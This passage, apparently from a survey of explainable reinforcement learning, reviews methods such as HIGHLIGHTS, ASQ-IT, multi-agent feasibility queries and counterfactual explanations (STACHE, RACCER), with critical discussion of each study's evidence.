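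x(s) ← x(s) + α × [c + x(s′) − x(s)]

Here c is 1 if the robot has just jammed and 0 otherwise, α is a small learning rate such as 0.1, and x stays at 0 in the states where a run ends. On average, the estimate for the passage stops changing when x(N) = 0.1 + 0.1 × x(N), which is the equation the model checker solves. The program reaches an estimate of about 1/9 without being given the probabilities.

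Sutton and colleagues (2011) built an architecture, *Horde*, from such predictions. Each learner, called a demon, answers one question about the future, such as how much of some sensor signal a robot will receive. A question specifies a policy, a signal to add up, and when to stop adding. These predictions are called general value functions, because an ordinary value function is the special case in which the signal is the reward. Many demons can learn at once from a single stream of experience, including about policies the robot isn't following. In principle, a delivery robot could use its daily runs to learn to predict its risk of jamming and its chance of needing a second attempt.

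However, someone has to choose the questions before learning starts, and each new question requires a new learner. The estimates are also based only on the runs observed. After twenty runs without a jam, the learned probability is still at its starting value, usually 0, and the user can't tell from it that the real probability could be 15%.

### Success probabilities as explanations

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) wanted robots to justify their actions by the chance of success. Most people can't interpret an action value of −0.181, but they can understand that going left has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. The paper compares three ways to estimate this probability.

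The simplest way to estimate the probability of success is to count. For every state and action, the program records how often the agent took that action in that state and how often the run then succeeded, and divides the second number by the first. Storing every run takes a lot of memory. The counts also include runs from early training, when the agent performed worse, so the estimate partly reflects that earlier behavior.

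Alternatively, the agent can learn the success probability alongside its action values, using the update shown above for the jam with success as the signal. This requires one extra number for each state and action, or a second network if there are too many states for a table.

The cheapest method converts the action value itself. If the only reward, R, comes at the end and the discount factor is γ, an agent that is n steps from the goal has an action value Q of about R × γⁿ. Cruz and colleagues turn this distance into a probability with the formula

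P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ × log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

and limit the result to between 0 and 1. The factor σ stands for the amount of randomness in the environment. The researchers chose the logarithm's shape to fit the curves from the other two methods, so it doesn't follow from the definition of a probability.

In simulation, a robot had to cross a floor of six rooms to a table without taking one of the exits. Cruz and colleagues averaged the results of 20 agents over 300 runs and used the counts as the baseline. The converted probabilities came closest to the counts, typically differing by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the learned ones typically differed by 10 to 13. Counts with artificial noise added differed by 13 to 16 points. The baseline counts are themselves only estimates, but with six rooms, a model checker could have computed the true values.

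A more serious problem is that the conversion's result is presented as a probability but measures distance. With γ = 0.9, every additional step lowers the result by about 2.3 percentage points, even if success is certain. Suppose the delivery robot received +1 for a delivery and −1 for a jam, like the robot in the simulation. Before the correction for randomness, which is the same for both routes, the formula would give the shortcut a 92% chance of success and the corridor 91%. The true figures are 89% and 100%, so a customer who relied on the formula would choose the shortcut, which can jam.

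Cruz and colleagues also applied the conversion to a robot arm that sorts objects using a camera, where counting was not feasible. The resulting explanation gave a 59% chance of sorting everything after grabbing an object, and 38% after moving left. They did not compare the 59% with how often the arm succeeded. That check would be simple, and without it the percentages are better used to rank the actions than to forecast success.

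*Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) later extended the counting method to a simulated spaceship with three subtasks: leaving an area with black holes, collecting a shield and flying to a wormhole. It computes a success probability for each subtask as well as for the whole task, which can help locate the difficult part.

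### A network that answers questions about reachability

All of these learners answer one fixed question each. Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, trained a single network to answer many kinds of questions and to choose actions as well. The network is called QDIN, short for Query-Conditioned Deterministic Inference Networks. It takes a state and a query as input and has a separate module for each kind of answer:

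| Query type | Example | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Which action is best here? | A layer that gives each action a probability |
| Set | Which squares are within reach in H steps? | Layers that produce a map of the grid |
| Path | How far is it to the goal, and by what route? | A recurrent network that picks waypoints one after another |
| Comparison | Which of two goals is preferable? | A network that processes both goals in the same way and compares the results |

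One part of the network processes the grid and another encodes the query. An attention mechanism then selects the grid features relevant to the query and passes them to the right module. A program generates the training queries and computes the correct answers from the environment's rules. Training also penalizes inconsistent answers, such as predicting that a goal can be reached within ten steps but is twelve steps away.

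Zakershahrak compared three ways of training. The overlap in the table is the number of squares in both the predicted and the true set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Measure | Trained only to act | Trained only on queries | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap for reachable squares | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average error in distance | 8.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Correct comparisons | 74% | 92% | 88% |
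| Return | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

Zakershahrak concludes that a network needs different internal representations for knowing its environment and for acting well in it. But a simpler explanation for the low return of 0.31 is that the network was never trained to collect rewards. The last column is more useful in practice because it shows that a network trained on both tasks loses little performance on either, so a developer could add the query modules without making the agent much worse at its job.

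The paper opens by asking whether a warehouse robot can reach the loading dock. A warehouse manager who asks this probably wants to know whether the robot will get there, but QDIN only answers whether it could. A square belongs to the correct answer if any sequence of at most H actions leads to it, regardless of the policy. For the delivery robot, the correct map for one move from S would contain the passage, the first corridor square and the charger, even though the robot never visits the charger. The network with a return of 0.31 had an almost perfect map of where an agent could go but was poor at reaching the rewards.

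A high overlap can also hide the most important error. If 200 squares are within reach and the network misses only the one with the open stairwell, the overlap is 0.995. QDIN can decline to answer when its confidence is low, but even when it withheld 20% of its answers, its accuracy on the rest was only 95%.

Zakershahrak tested QDIN only in grid worlds of 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 squares, where each action always has the same result in a given state. An ordinary search algorithm can determine exactly whether a square is reachable in these worlds. QDIN's advantage is that it answers most queries in under 10 milliseconds, whereas exact algorithms need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. For environments where results are random, Zakershahrak suggests that the network could output probabilities, but has not tested this. To forecast what an agent will do, QDIN's developers would also have to train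 it on answers from the policy's own runs or its induced chain instead of the current ones.

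## How can a user find examples of a behaviour?

A reach probability of 1/9 measures how often the delivery robot jams, but someone who has to redesign the passage may want to see a jam. Most footage of the robot would be dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, and warn that viewers may give up before anything important happens. A program can shorten the viewing by picking clips according to a fixed rule or by searching the recordings for a behaviour the user describes.

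### Clips chosen by importance

HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that picks the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. It calculates the importance of a state s from the agent's action values, written Q(s, a):

I(s) = max over all actions a of Q(s, a) − min over all actions a of Q(s, a)

Saulières traces this measure back to work by Clouse in 1996. At S, the delivery robot's best action is the shortcut, worth 6.22, and its worst is the trip to the charger, worth −1, so the importance of S is 7.22. If the robot's only action in the passage is to try again, the best and worst values there are the same, so the passage has an importance of 0 even though the robot jams there. A viewer would therefore see a jam only if it happened to follow one of the selected moments at S.

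In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept a list of the five most important states. When the agent entered a state more important than the least important one on the list, the new state replaced it. Each clip covered 40 states, including ten after the important one, to give the viewer context. The five clips could be nearly identical, so Amir and Amir also made a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares a new state only with the most similar one on the list, so a less important scene can stay on the list if it differs from the others.

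To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. Their odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the recording. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early in the game, which made it look reckless.

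In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the original for the two agents that were hardest to tell apart. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* later tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on neural-network agents with 133 people, and it again did better than randomly sampled clips. The choice of clips made more difference than adding heat maps to them.

HIGHLIGHTS is still a common point of comparison, for instance in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on describing policies in text. But its clips do not show how often a scene occurs, and its importance scores come from the agent's own action values, so a summary of a badly trained agent may leave out situations that people care about. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), Amitai and Amir note that two agents of very different ability can look alike if they act the same way in the important states. Viewers may not notice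 such gaps. In Amir and Amir's experiments, people's confidence did not always match how well they chose, perhaps because they could not know what the summary had left out.

### From free text to drop-down menus

A viewer who wants to see how a car changes lanes may not find a lane change among the clips from HIGHLIGHTS. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024), in *ASQ-IT*, built a program that lets the viewer ask for one. They tested it on Highway, a simulation in which the agent drives a car on a four-lane road, and Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river.

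In pilot studies, the researchers first let people write queries in their own words. They asked, for example, what behaviours participants would consider problematic or be curious to see. The answers showed what interested people, but many were too vague for a program to search for. "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" doesn't specify how much time. "The Frog gets across the obstacle the fastest" doesn't specify which obstacle, or what to compare the frog with. "The Frog can jump longer" could refer to distance or time.

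The researchers then taught participants a template with a start state, an end state and optional conditions in between. "The frog crosses the river without turning back" became a clip that starts before the river, ends above it and contains no "down" action. These queries were better defined, but people still had to type them correctly. The final version therefore uses drop-down menus. (Amitai and colleagues have considered using a language model to translate free text, but think this could make the system perform worse, since the menus keep queries within bounds.)

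The options in the menus are predicates, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". A domain expert chooses them and writes a short function for each. The function for "in lane 1" checks whether the car's vertical position is within a certain range, and the one for "behind" compares the car's position with those of other cars in the same lane. The program can then label every recorded frame automatically. Predicates can also describe actions, so a Frogger user can search for clips in which the frog moves down.

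A few menus allow many combinations. The Highway version offers 5 start positions, 5 start lanes, 6 end positions, 5 end lanes and 40 constraints, or 30,000 possible queries. The Frogger version allows almost 11 billion. But users can ask only about what the expert has included. Many participants in the later usability study wanted to specify the car's speed or its distance from other cars, and the menus had no options for these.

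### The logic behind the menus

ASQ-IT translates each query into linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is a sequence of states, which here are the frames of a clip. The logic combines predicates with "and" and "not", and adds four operators that refer to time. The table applies these operators to two clips of three frames each. In clip A, the car stays in lane 1 and comes up behind another car in the last frame. In clip B, the car spends two frames in lane 1, then moves to lane 2, and never has a car in front of it.

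| Operator | Example | Meaning | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, "eventually" | F behind | The car is behind another car in at least one frame | Yes | No |
| G, "always" | G lane-1 | The car is in lane 1 in every frame | Yes | No |
| U, "until" | lane-1 U behind | The car stays in lane 1 until it is behind another car, which must happen | Yes | No |
| X, "next" | X lane-1 | The car is in lane 1 in the second frame | Yes | Yes |

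Users never see these formulas. They choose a start state, an end state and, if they like, a constraint on what happens in between. Suppose a user wants to see the car go from lane 1 to lane 4 and is also interested in whether it is behind another car. The constraint "stays constant" gives

lane-1 and behind, and X (behind U lane-4)

which matches clips where the car follows other cars until it reaches lane 4. The constraint "changes" gives

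lane-1 and behind, and F (not behind), and F G lane-4

which matches clips where the car starts behind another car, is free of it at some point and finishes in lane 4. A third constraint, "changes into", requires one predicate to give way to another, such as lane 1 to lane 2.

Because the traces here are finite, F G ("eventually always") only requires the condition to hold in the last frame, as De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. If the car is in lane 4 in the last frame, it is always in lane 4 from that frame on.

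Such subtleties are a good reason to hide the formulas from users. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested people at a symposium on these logics, and about a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, most of them unfamiliar with formal methods, whether a specification in a related logic guaranteed that a team would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three only 45% of the time. Translating the symbols into English made no clear difference, so replacing F with the word "eventually" may not be enough. ASQ-IT's menus also limit how people can combine the operators.

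### How the program finds a clip

Before users ask any questions, the program runs the agent in a simulator and stores the labelled frames. It needs no access to the agent's network, the rewards or the transition probabilities. When a user submits a query, the program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads one frame at a time and records only how far a possible match has progressed. For "start in lane 1, end in lane 4", the automaton records whether lane 1 has appeared and whether lane 4 has appeared after it.

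Suppose that the recording contains these eight frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The search has three steps:

1. The program reads forward until the frames so far end with a match. This happens at frame 6, when the car first reaches lane 4 after having been in lane 1. The program now knows where the clip ends but not where it should start.
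2. It reads backward from frame 6 with a reversed automaton, in which the start and end points have swapped places and all transitions run the other way. At frame 3, it finds lane 1. The clip is therefore frames 3 to 6, without the extra time in lane 1 at frame 2.
3. It continues from frame 7 to look for more matches, until it reaches the end of the recording.

The program reads each frame at most twice to find one clip, so the search time grows in proportion to the length of the recording. In a test with ten queries, the search took 0.19 seconds on average, building the automaton 1.16 seconds and producing the video 0.39 seconds. Long formulas can produce enormous automata, but the menus keep the formulas short.

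Amitai and colleagues proved that the search finds a match whenever the recording contains one. However, users see only matches between a set minimum and maximum length, because a very long clip may meet the start and end conditions while showing many unrelated behaviours.

### Can people without training use it?

Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 lay participants online for their first study and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training and some time to try the system, participants answered six questions on the Highway environment, choosing from four options each time. They had to match a clip to the query that could have produced it in two questions, a written description to a query in two, and a query to a description in the other two.

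About 90% of participants answered correctly on four of the six questions. Accuracy on the other two was lower but still better than guessing. Two misunderstandings accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Some participants confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored the constraint and looked only at the start and end states. Participants generally rated the system as effective but were neutral about its efficiency, and several wanted fewer options.

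The results show that most people can recognise the right query among four. Turning their own question into a query is harder, because they have to choose from 30,000 possibilities without a shortlist. The study did not measure how well people can do this.

### Looking for a planted fault

In the second study, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for a fault the researchers had built into a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Then a second policy took over and tried to crash into other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five used a version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with 40 clips sorted by importance. Each student thought aloud during a session of about 45 minutes.

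As a warm-up, the students examined another faulty agent and tried to identify the trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users found it, mostly by searching for one option after another. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to watch whatever came next and mainly chose the option they had seen most often.

The students then watched two clips of the crashing agent and suggested what might trigger its behaviour. They used their system to test these ideas, then gave a final answer. The researchers awarded 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 if it was one of several suggestions, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for anything else.

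| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before testing their ideas | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean score for the final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Suggested the exact trigger at first | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |

The ASQ-IT users improved and the HIGHLIGHTS users got worse, but the ASQ-IT users started lower, with a mean of 1.0, so they had more room to improve. The scoring also exaggerates the changes. Students had to settle on one final answer, so nobody could score 2 points at the end. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had started with 2, so their scores had to change. The sample is also very small. If the five correct final answers had been randomly distributed among the 13 students, the ASQ-IT group would have had at least four of them about 32% of the time.

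How the students worked is more informative than their scores. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. One ASQ-IT user first thought the car lost control when it was trying to catch up with faster traffic, but found the right trigger after nine queries and 72 clips. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger at first but gave it up for a more general answer. One complained that "watching the same behavior again and again" did not help, because they needed a clip that could prove them wrong. HIGHLIGHTS also tended to select moments just before a crash, which did not always include the trigger.

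The task suited ASQ-IT because users could select both parts of the trigger, "lane 2" and "above", from the menus. They could not have searched for a fault that depended on the car's speed. An experimenter was also present throughout and explained the system when someone misunderstood it.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't yet know what to ask could start with HIGHLIGHTS, then use ASQ-IT to investigate anything that looks odd.

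### What clips cannot show

An operator who searches 20 recorded runs of the delivery robot for a visit to the charger will find none, because the robot never goes there. A search for a jam may also find nothing, because the robot sometimes completes 20 runs without one. An empty result therefore does not show that a behaviour is impossible, although the number of runs can put an upper limit on its probability.

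More recordings help users find rare events, but not if the simulator never creates the right conditions, the predicates don't capture what the user has in mind, or the only matches are longer than the maximum clip length. Proving that the robot will never visit the charger requires checking the Markov chain induced by its policy.

Matching clips can also mislead, because the system shows only clips that satisfy the query. One student in the second study searched for clips in which the car started in lane 3 and ended in lane 1, hoping to see whether it could manage this or would crash. The experimenter had to explain that the car would end up in lane 1 in every clip. A user who wants to know how often the car fails should leave the end state open and count the outcomes across all the matches, because ASQ-IT initially shows at most four, chosen at random.

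A clip also shows what happened but not why. Amitai and colleagues noticed that their frog sometimes moved down for no apparent reason. A user can search for clips in which it does this while the road ahead is clear, and may find something the clips have in common. But the frog may be responding to something else that was present each time. The students who solved the crash task found out when the car's behaviour changed, but they could not have learned from any clip that a second policy had taken over.

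## Why does the agent not do what I expected?

Someone who asks why a frog moved away from its goal probably expected it to do something else, such as jump forward. Researchers call this expected alternative the foil. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour, points out that people with different foils need different explanations of the same action. A customer who expected the delivery robot to take the corridor needs to know that the shortcut has a higher expected return, while one who expected it to charge first needs to know that a trip to the charger earns no reward.

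People often leave the foil unsaid, as they did in most of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), a study of how people interpret such questions, uses the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

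A program can avoid this mistake by asking users what they expected and then trying it out. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's run with an alternative one. In a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, the user proposes the first actions of the alternative run, the agent's policy determines the rest, and the program compares the rewards of the two runs. This is practical for one robot and a few actions, but few users would want to specify every move of every robot in a team.

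### Asking about a sequence of tasks

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let users describe an alternative by its tasks. A user states which robots should complete which tasks in what order, and can leave the rest open. In the paper's main example, three robots have to fight a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. The program first shows the user a plan that the robots do follow:

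| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot I | – | Obstacle | Victim |
| Robot II | Fire | Obstacle | – |
| Robot III | Fire | – | Victim |

Suppose the user expected robots I and II to remove the obstacle first, robot I to rescue the victim alone, and robots II and III to fight the fire last. The program handles the question as follows:

1. It runs the trained policy many times and builds a policy abstraction, a smaller model that records only which robot has completed which tasks. All situations with the same record become one abstract state, wherever the robots are standing. The program counts how often each abstract state follows another.
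2. It translates the user's plan into a formula: P>0 [F (obstacle by I and II, and F (victim by I, and F (fire by II and III)))]. F again means "eventually", and P>0 means that the probability is above zero. The formula is in PCTL*, an extension of PCTL that allows one "eventually" inside another.
3. A model checker searches the abstraction for a path that fits the formula. If there is one, the program answers that the plan is feasible.
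4. If there is none, the runs may simply have missed it, so the program collects more. It starts them from situations in which the robots have already completed as much of the user's plan as possible, and prefers those it has sampled least. In the experiments, it added ten runs of up to 50 steps each.
5. It checks the formula again. If there is still no matching path, it calls the plan infeasible and explains why.

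To find the reasons, the program finds the first step that fails, which here is removing the obstacle. It then uses Boolean minimisation, a method for shortening logical conditions, to find what distinguishes the abstract states in which robots have just removed the obstacle from all the others. Whenever robots have just removed the obstacle, robots II and III have already fought the fire. The program therefore reports that the robots cannot remove the obstacle because they must fight the fire first.

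The program then repairs the plan by moving the fire task to the front, and checks again. The rescue now fails because robot I has only rescued the victim together with robot III. The program reports that robot I needs robot III's help and adds robot III to that step. The repaired plan matches a path, so the loop ends, and the user has a reason for each failed step. If the robots did not complete a task in any run, the program reports this and removes the task from the plan.

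### Run times and a test with people

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on three team sizes in each of four simulated environments. Feasible queries took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds and infeasible ones 2.2 to 126.8 seconds. The table shows the largest team in each environment.

| Environment | Robots | Tasks | Abstract states | Feasible query | Infeasible query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
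| Collecting food | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Doors held open by pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

The models stay small because trained robots tend to repeat themselves. Five robots and five tasks allow 2²⁵, or about 34 million, records of who has done what, but only 445 occurred in the search and rescue runs. The slowest query was in one of the smallest models, probably because of Boolean minimisation. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of yes-no facts, and nine robots and five tasks make 45 of them.

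In a study with 88 participants, probably students, each question showed a plan the robots could carry out, a plan they could not, and an explanation. Participants then judged whether a third plan was feasible. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 of 4 with a baseline that Boggess and colleagues adapted from a method for single agents.

Choosing at random between "yes", "no" and "not sure" would give about 1.3 correct answers, so the baseline did worse than no explanation. The paper's example suggests that the baseline misled people by giving only the first failure, which is that the fire must come before the obstacle. The third plan starts with the fire, so a careful reader would conclude that it works, but it fails because robot I rescues the victim alone.

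The study therefore makes a good case for naming every failure, but the gap is large partly because participants could not answer some of the questions from the baseline's explanations. They also didn't seem to notice what was missing, since they rated the two kinds of explanation about equally complete, with no significant difference. They did rate the new explanations as more satisfying and more detailed.

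### Can the program's answers be trusted?

If the program labels a plan infeasible, no sampled behaviour matched it. Boggess and colleagues write that with enough runs of sufficient length, a plan without a match is infeasible "with high probability", but they do not calculate this probability. If the robots followed the user's plan in one run out of 20, ten independent runs would miss it about 60% of the time. The earlier runs also count as evidence, so the program should show the user how many runs it has examined in total.

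Another problem is that a plan counts as "feasible" if the policy can ever produce it, however rarely. If the policy draws its actions at random, almost any order of tasks that the environment allows will usually be feasible, and a plan called infeasible may only be rare. A user whose plan is feasible learns that the robots could follow it, but not why they usually don't.

Even a "yes" can be wrong, because the abstraction may join pieces of different runs. Suppose robots have four tasks, A to D. In one run, they complete A, B and C in that order and then get stuck. In another, the same robots complete B first, then A, C and D. After C, both runs are in the same abstract state, because it records who has completed which tasks but not in what order. The abstraction therefore contains the path A, B, C, D, and the program would report this plan as feasible even if the robots always get stuck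 after starting with A.

The proof in the paper's appendix does not cover this case. It starts from the premise that every step of an abstract path comes from at least one real decision, and concludes that some real run must match the whole path. But the steps may come from runs that cannot be combined. The program could confirm a "yes" by finding one real run that contains the whole sequence and showing it to the user. The second half of the proof, on infeasible plans, shows that the repair loop always ends. The paper then calls the explanations correct "by definition", without showing that the conditions they name are the real causes.

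This matters most when an explanation is worded as a fact about the world. "The robots cannot remove the obstacle because the fire must be fought first" suggests that something like flames blocks the way. The evidence is only that these robots fought the fire first whenever they removed the obstacle, which could be a habit from training. For the delivery robot, the same method would produce the explanation that it must enter the passage before it can reach the dock, because every successful run goes through the passage. But the corridor also leads to the dock.

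An operator who believes the robots cannot start with the obstacle has no reason to retrain them or send them there by remote control. A more accurate answer would be "In all recorded runs, these robots fought the fire before they removed the obstacle." To find out whether the order is necessary, someone has to examine the environment, for example by making the robots try the obstacle first in a simulator.

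*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents a later version of the method, whose explanations indicate some of the uncertainty. It considers robots that act independently, see only their surroundings and share no clock, so the program often can't determine whether one robot finished its task before another did. If the order of tasks B and C is unclear, the explanation states that B "may" need to be completed before C. The program also summarises each run separately, so no summary mixes pieces of different runs.

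In one study, 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these explanations than with a baseline that explained each robot separately. However, "may" covers only uncertainty about the order of tasks, and the program still uses "must" for conditions it has only observed. Being careful can also make an answer useless. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the explanations of when the robots do a task contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

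### The smallest change that would alter the action

A user can also ask what would have to be different for the agent to act as expected. The answer is a counterfactual state, a situation similar to the real one but in which the agent chooses another action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes the closest such states exactly for agents whose states consist of separate facts, such as a taxi's position, its passenger's location and the destination.

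To measure how far apart two states are, STACHE adds up the differences between numbers, such as coordinates, and counts 1 for every other fact that differs. Moving the taxi by two squares and changing the destination gives a distance of 3. Starting from the real state, the program tries all changes of size 1, asks the policy for its action in each resulting state, and continues outwards from those where the action stays the same. It returns two results:

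- the minimal counterfactuals, which are the closest states in which the action changes
- the robustness region, which contains all the states that can be reached from the real one by a chain of small changes without the action ever changing

Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to a taxi at three stages of training. When the fully trained taxi was at its passenger's location, it chose to pick up the passenger, and the robustness region had only three states. These differed only in the destination, which does not matter for a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. When the trained taxi was driving south towards its passenger, the region had 125 states. A half-trained taxi drove the wrong way in that same state, and any change to the state altered its action.

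A small region can therefore mean that the policy is precise or that it is unstable. In a second environment, an agent was moving forward across an empty room, and almost any change to the state made it turn instead. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that the policy is brittle there, but the region had two states, nearly the same number as the region for the correct pickup. To interpret the size, a developer has to know whether the action should depend on such details. The size also depends on which facts the developer uses to describe the state.

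Because STACHE queries the policy directly, its answers are true of the policy, but the changed state may be one the agent could never reach. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview with the researcher Jasmina Gajcin, illustrates this with chess. A player who asks when a certain move would be best may be shown a position that looks almost the same as the current one but can't be reached through legal moves. The player can't act on such an answer, though a developer can still use the position to test the policy.

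### Changes that the agent can reach

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, look for counterfactual states that the agent can get to from its current state. Their program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a state in which the agent chooses the action the user asked about. It scores each sequence on three measures, for which lower is better:

- **Reachability** is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
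- **Fidelity** is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose these actions itself.
- **Stochastic uncertainty** is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the desired action after the sequence, given that chance may interfere on the way.

The program adds up the three scores, with weights the developer can set, and returns the state with the lowest total. It finds candidates by building a tree of possible futures and extending the branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried. It repeats each sequence ten times in the simulator to estimate the uncertainty.

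Fidelity is meant to keep explanations typical of the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that needs a key to open a door. An explanation that the agent would have gone to the door if it had already picked up the red key may be true, but it is misleading if the agent always prefers the blue one. However, people who ask why the agent didn't do something are often asking about behaviour that is untypical of it. The delivery robot never chooses the corridor, so a path through the corridor would get the worst possible fidelity score, even though that path is what the customer wants to know about.

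Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which trains a neural network to alter a state until it looks like one in which the agent would choose the desired action. They ran the comparison in a frozen lake and a small grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls grow back in its way.

| | GANterfactual-RL, dragon | RACCER, dragon | GANterfactual-RL, lake | RACCER, lake |
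|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a changed state | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| State is possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent chooses the desired action there | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Agent chooses it when the path is repeated | 1% | 82% | 0% | 92% |

The last row exaggerates RACCER's advantage, because a state from GANterfactual-RL got the worst score whenever a search from the original state did not find it. GANterfactual-RL was also designed for images, which neither task used. The third row is a fairer comparison and shows that about half of GANterfactual-RL's states did not answer the question.

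RACCER found no answer for about a quarter of the questions in the dragon game. In 80 of these 123 cases, a well-trained agent would never need the action in question, so probably no answer existed. A program could report this to the user if it could distinguish these cases from the other 43, in which the search failed. Developers are especially likely to need explanations for agents that have trained only briefly, but RACCER answered only 43.5% of the questions about the frozen lake when the agent had trained for a tenth of the usual time.

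In a study of the dragon game, 121 people saw counterfactual states from one of the two programs and then predicted what the agent would do in new situations. They were right 76% of the time with RACCER and 71% with GANterfactual-RL. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it is unclear how much either program helped. Participants also had to choose whether an agent that avoids costs or one that saves time better fit a stated preference. They chose correctly 53% of the time with RACCER, hardly better than guessing, and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, which was not significantly different.

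RACCER searches only what could happen next, so it cannot help once the delivery robot has jammed. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) adds RACCER-Rewind, a version that goes back a few steps and searches for different actions the agent could have taken. For the jammed robot, it could go back to S and try the corridor. Gajcin also developed "even if" explanations, such as "the fruit would not have grown heavier even if there had been more rain." Users rated these highly, but the explanations had no significant effect on how well users understood the agent.

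Larger tasks are difficult for all these versions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested them on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations of a simulated bike-sharing system. The original RACCER took 191 seconds per explanation, RACCER-Rewind took 71 seconds, and a faster forward version called RACCER-Advance took 35 seconds. GANterfactual-RL took under a millisecond after about 16 hours of training, but 18% of the states it generated were implausible, for example with more bicycles at a station than it had room for.

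The explanations were also hard to use. RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 facts that describe the system (31%), and RACCER-Advance changed about 22. An operator would struggle to tell which of these changes altered the agent's action. Because there were so many possible actions, Gajcin and colleagues accepted any other action as an alternative. A state in which the agent moved seven bicycles instead of eight would therefore have counted as an explanation. They did not test the explanations with users.

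### Changing the task

A program can also change the actions or the policy instead of the state. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) finds the fewest changes to the actions in a recorded run that would have guaranteed a good enough expected result, even under the worst assumptions about the environment still considered possible. COUNTERPOL, a method described in *BXRL*, looks for the smallest change to the policy that achieves a given return.

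Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, change the task until the agent behaves as the user expected. In their example, a user expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it drives somewhere else first. Their program removes the walls from the model of the environment and retrains the taxi, which makes no difference. It then lets the taxi drive without fuel and retrains it, and the taxi goes straight to the passenger. The taxi had been stopping at a petrol station first, and the user probably didn't know that it needed fuel.

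The program receives a model of the task, the agent's learning algorithm, the actions the user expects in some states, and a list of permitted changes to the model. A change may remove a condition for an action, ignore one of its effects, or make a random result certain. The program looks for the smallest set of changes that makes an agent trained on the changed model take all the expected actions.

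The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of permitted changes, and the program has to train an agent for each combination it tries. Finkelstein and colleagues limited the search to three changes at a time. They also saved time by starting from the agent's existing policy and testing changes in groups. For example, if removing all the walls has no effect, the program doesn't need to test each wall separately. In tests on 12 environments, the fastest version reached at least 84% of the expected actions in every single-agent environment. In one of these environments, the full search took more than seven times as long.

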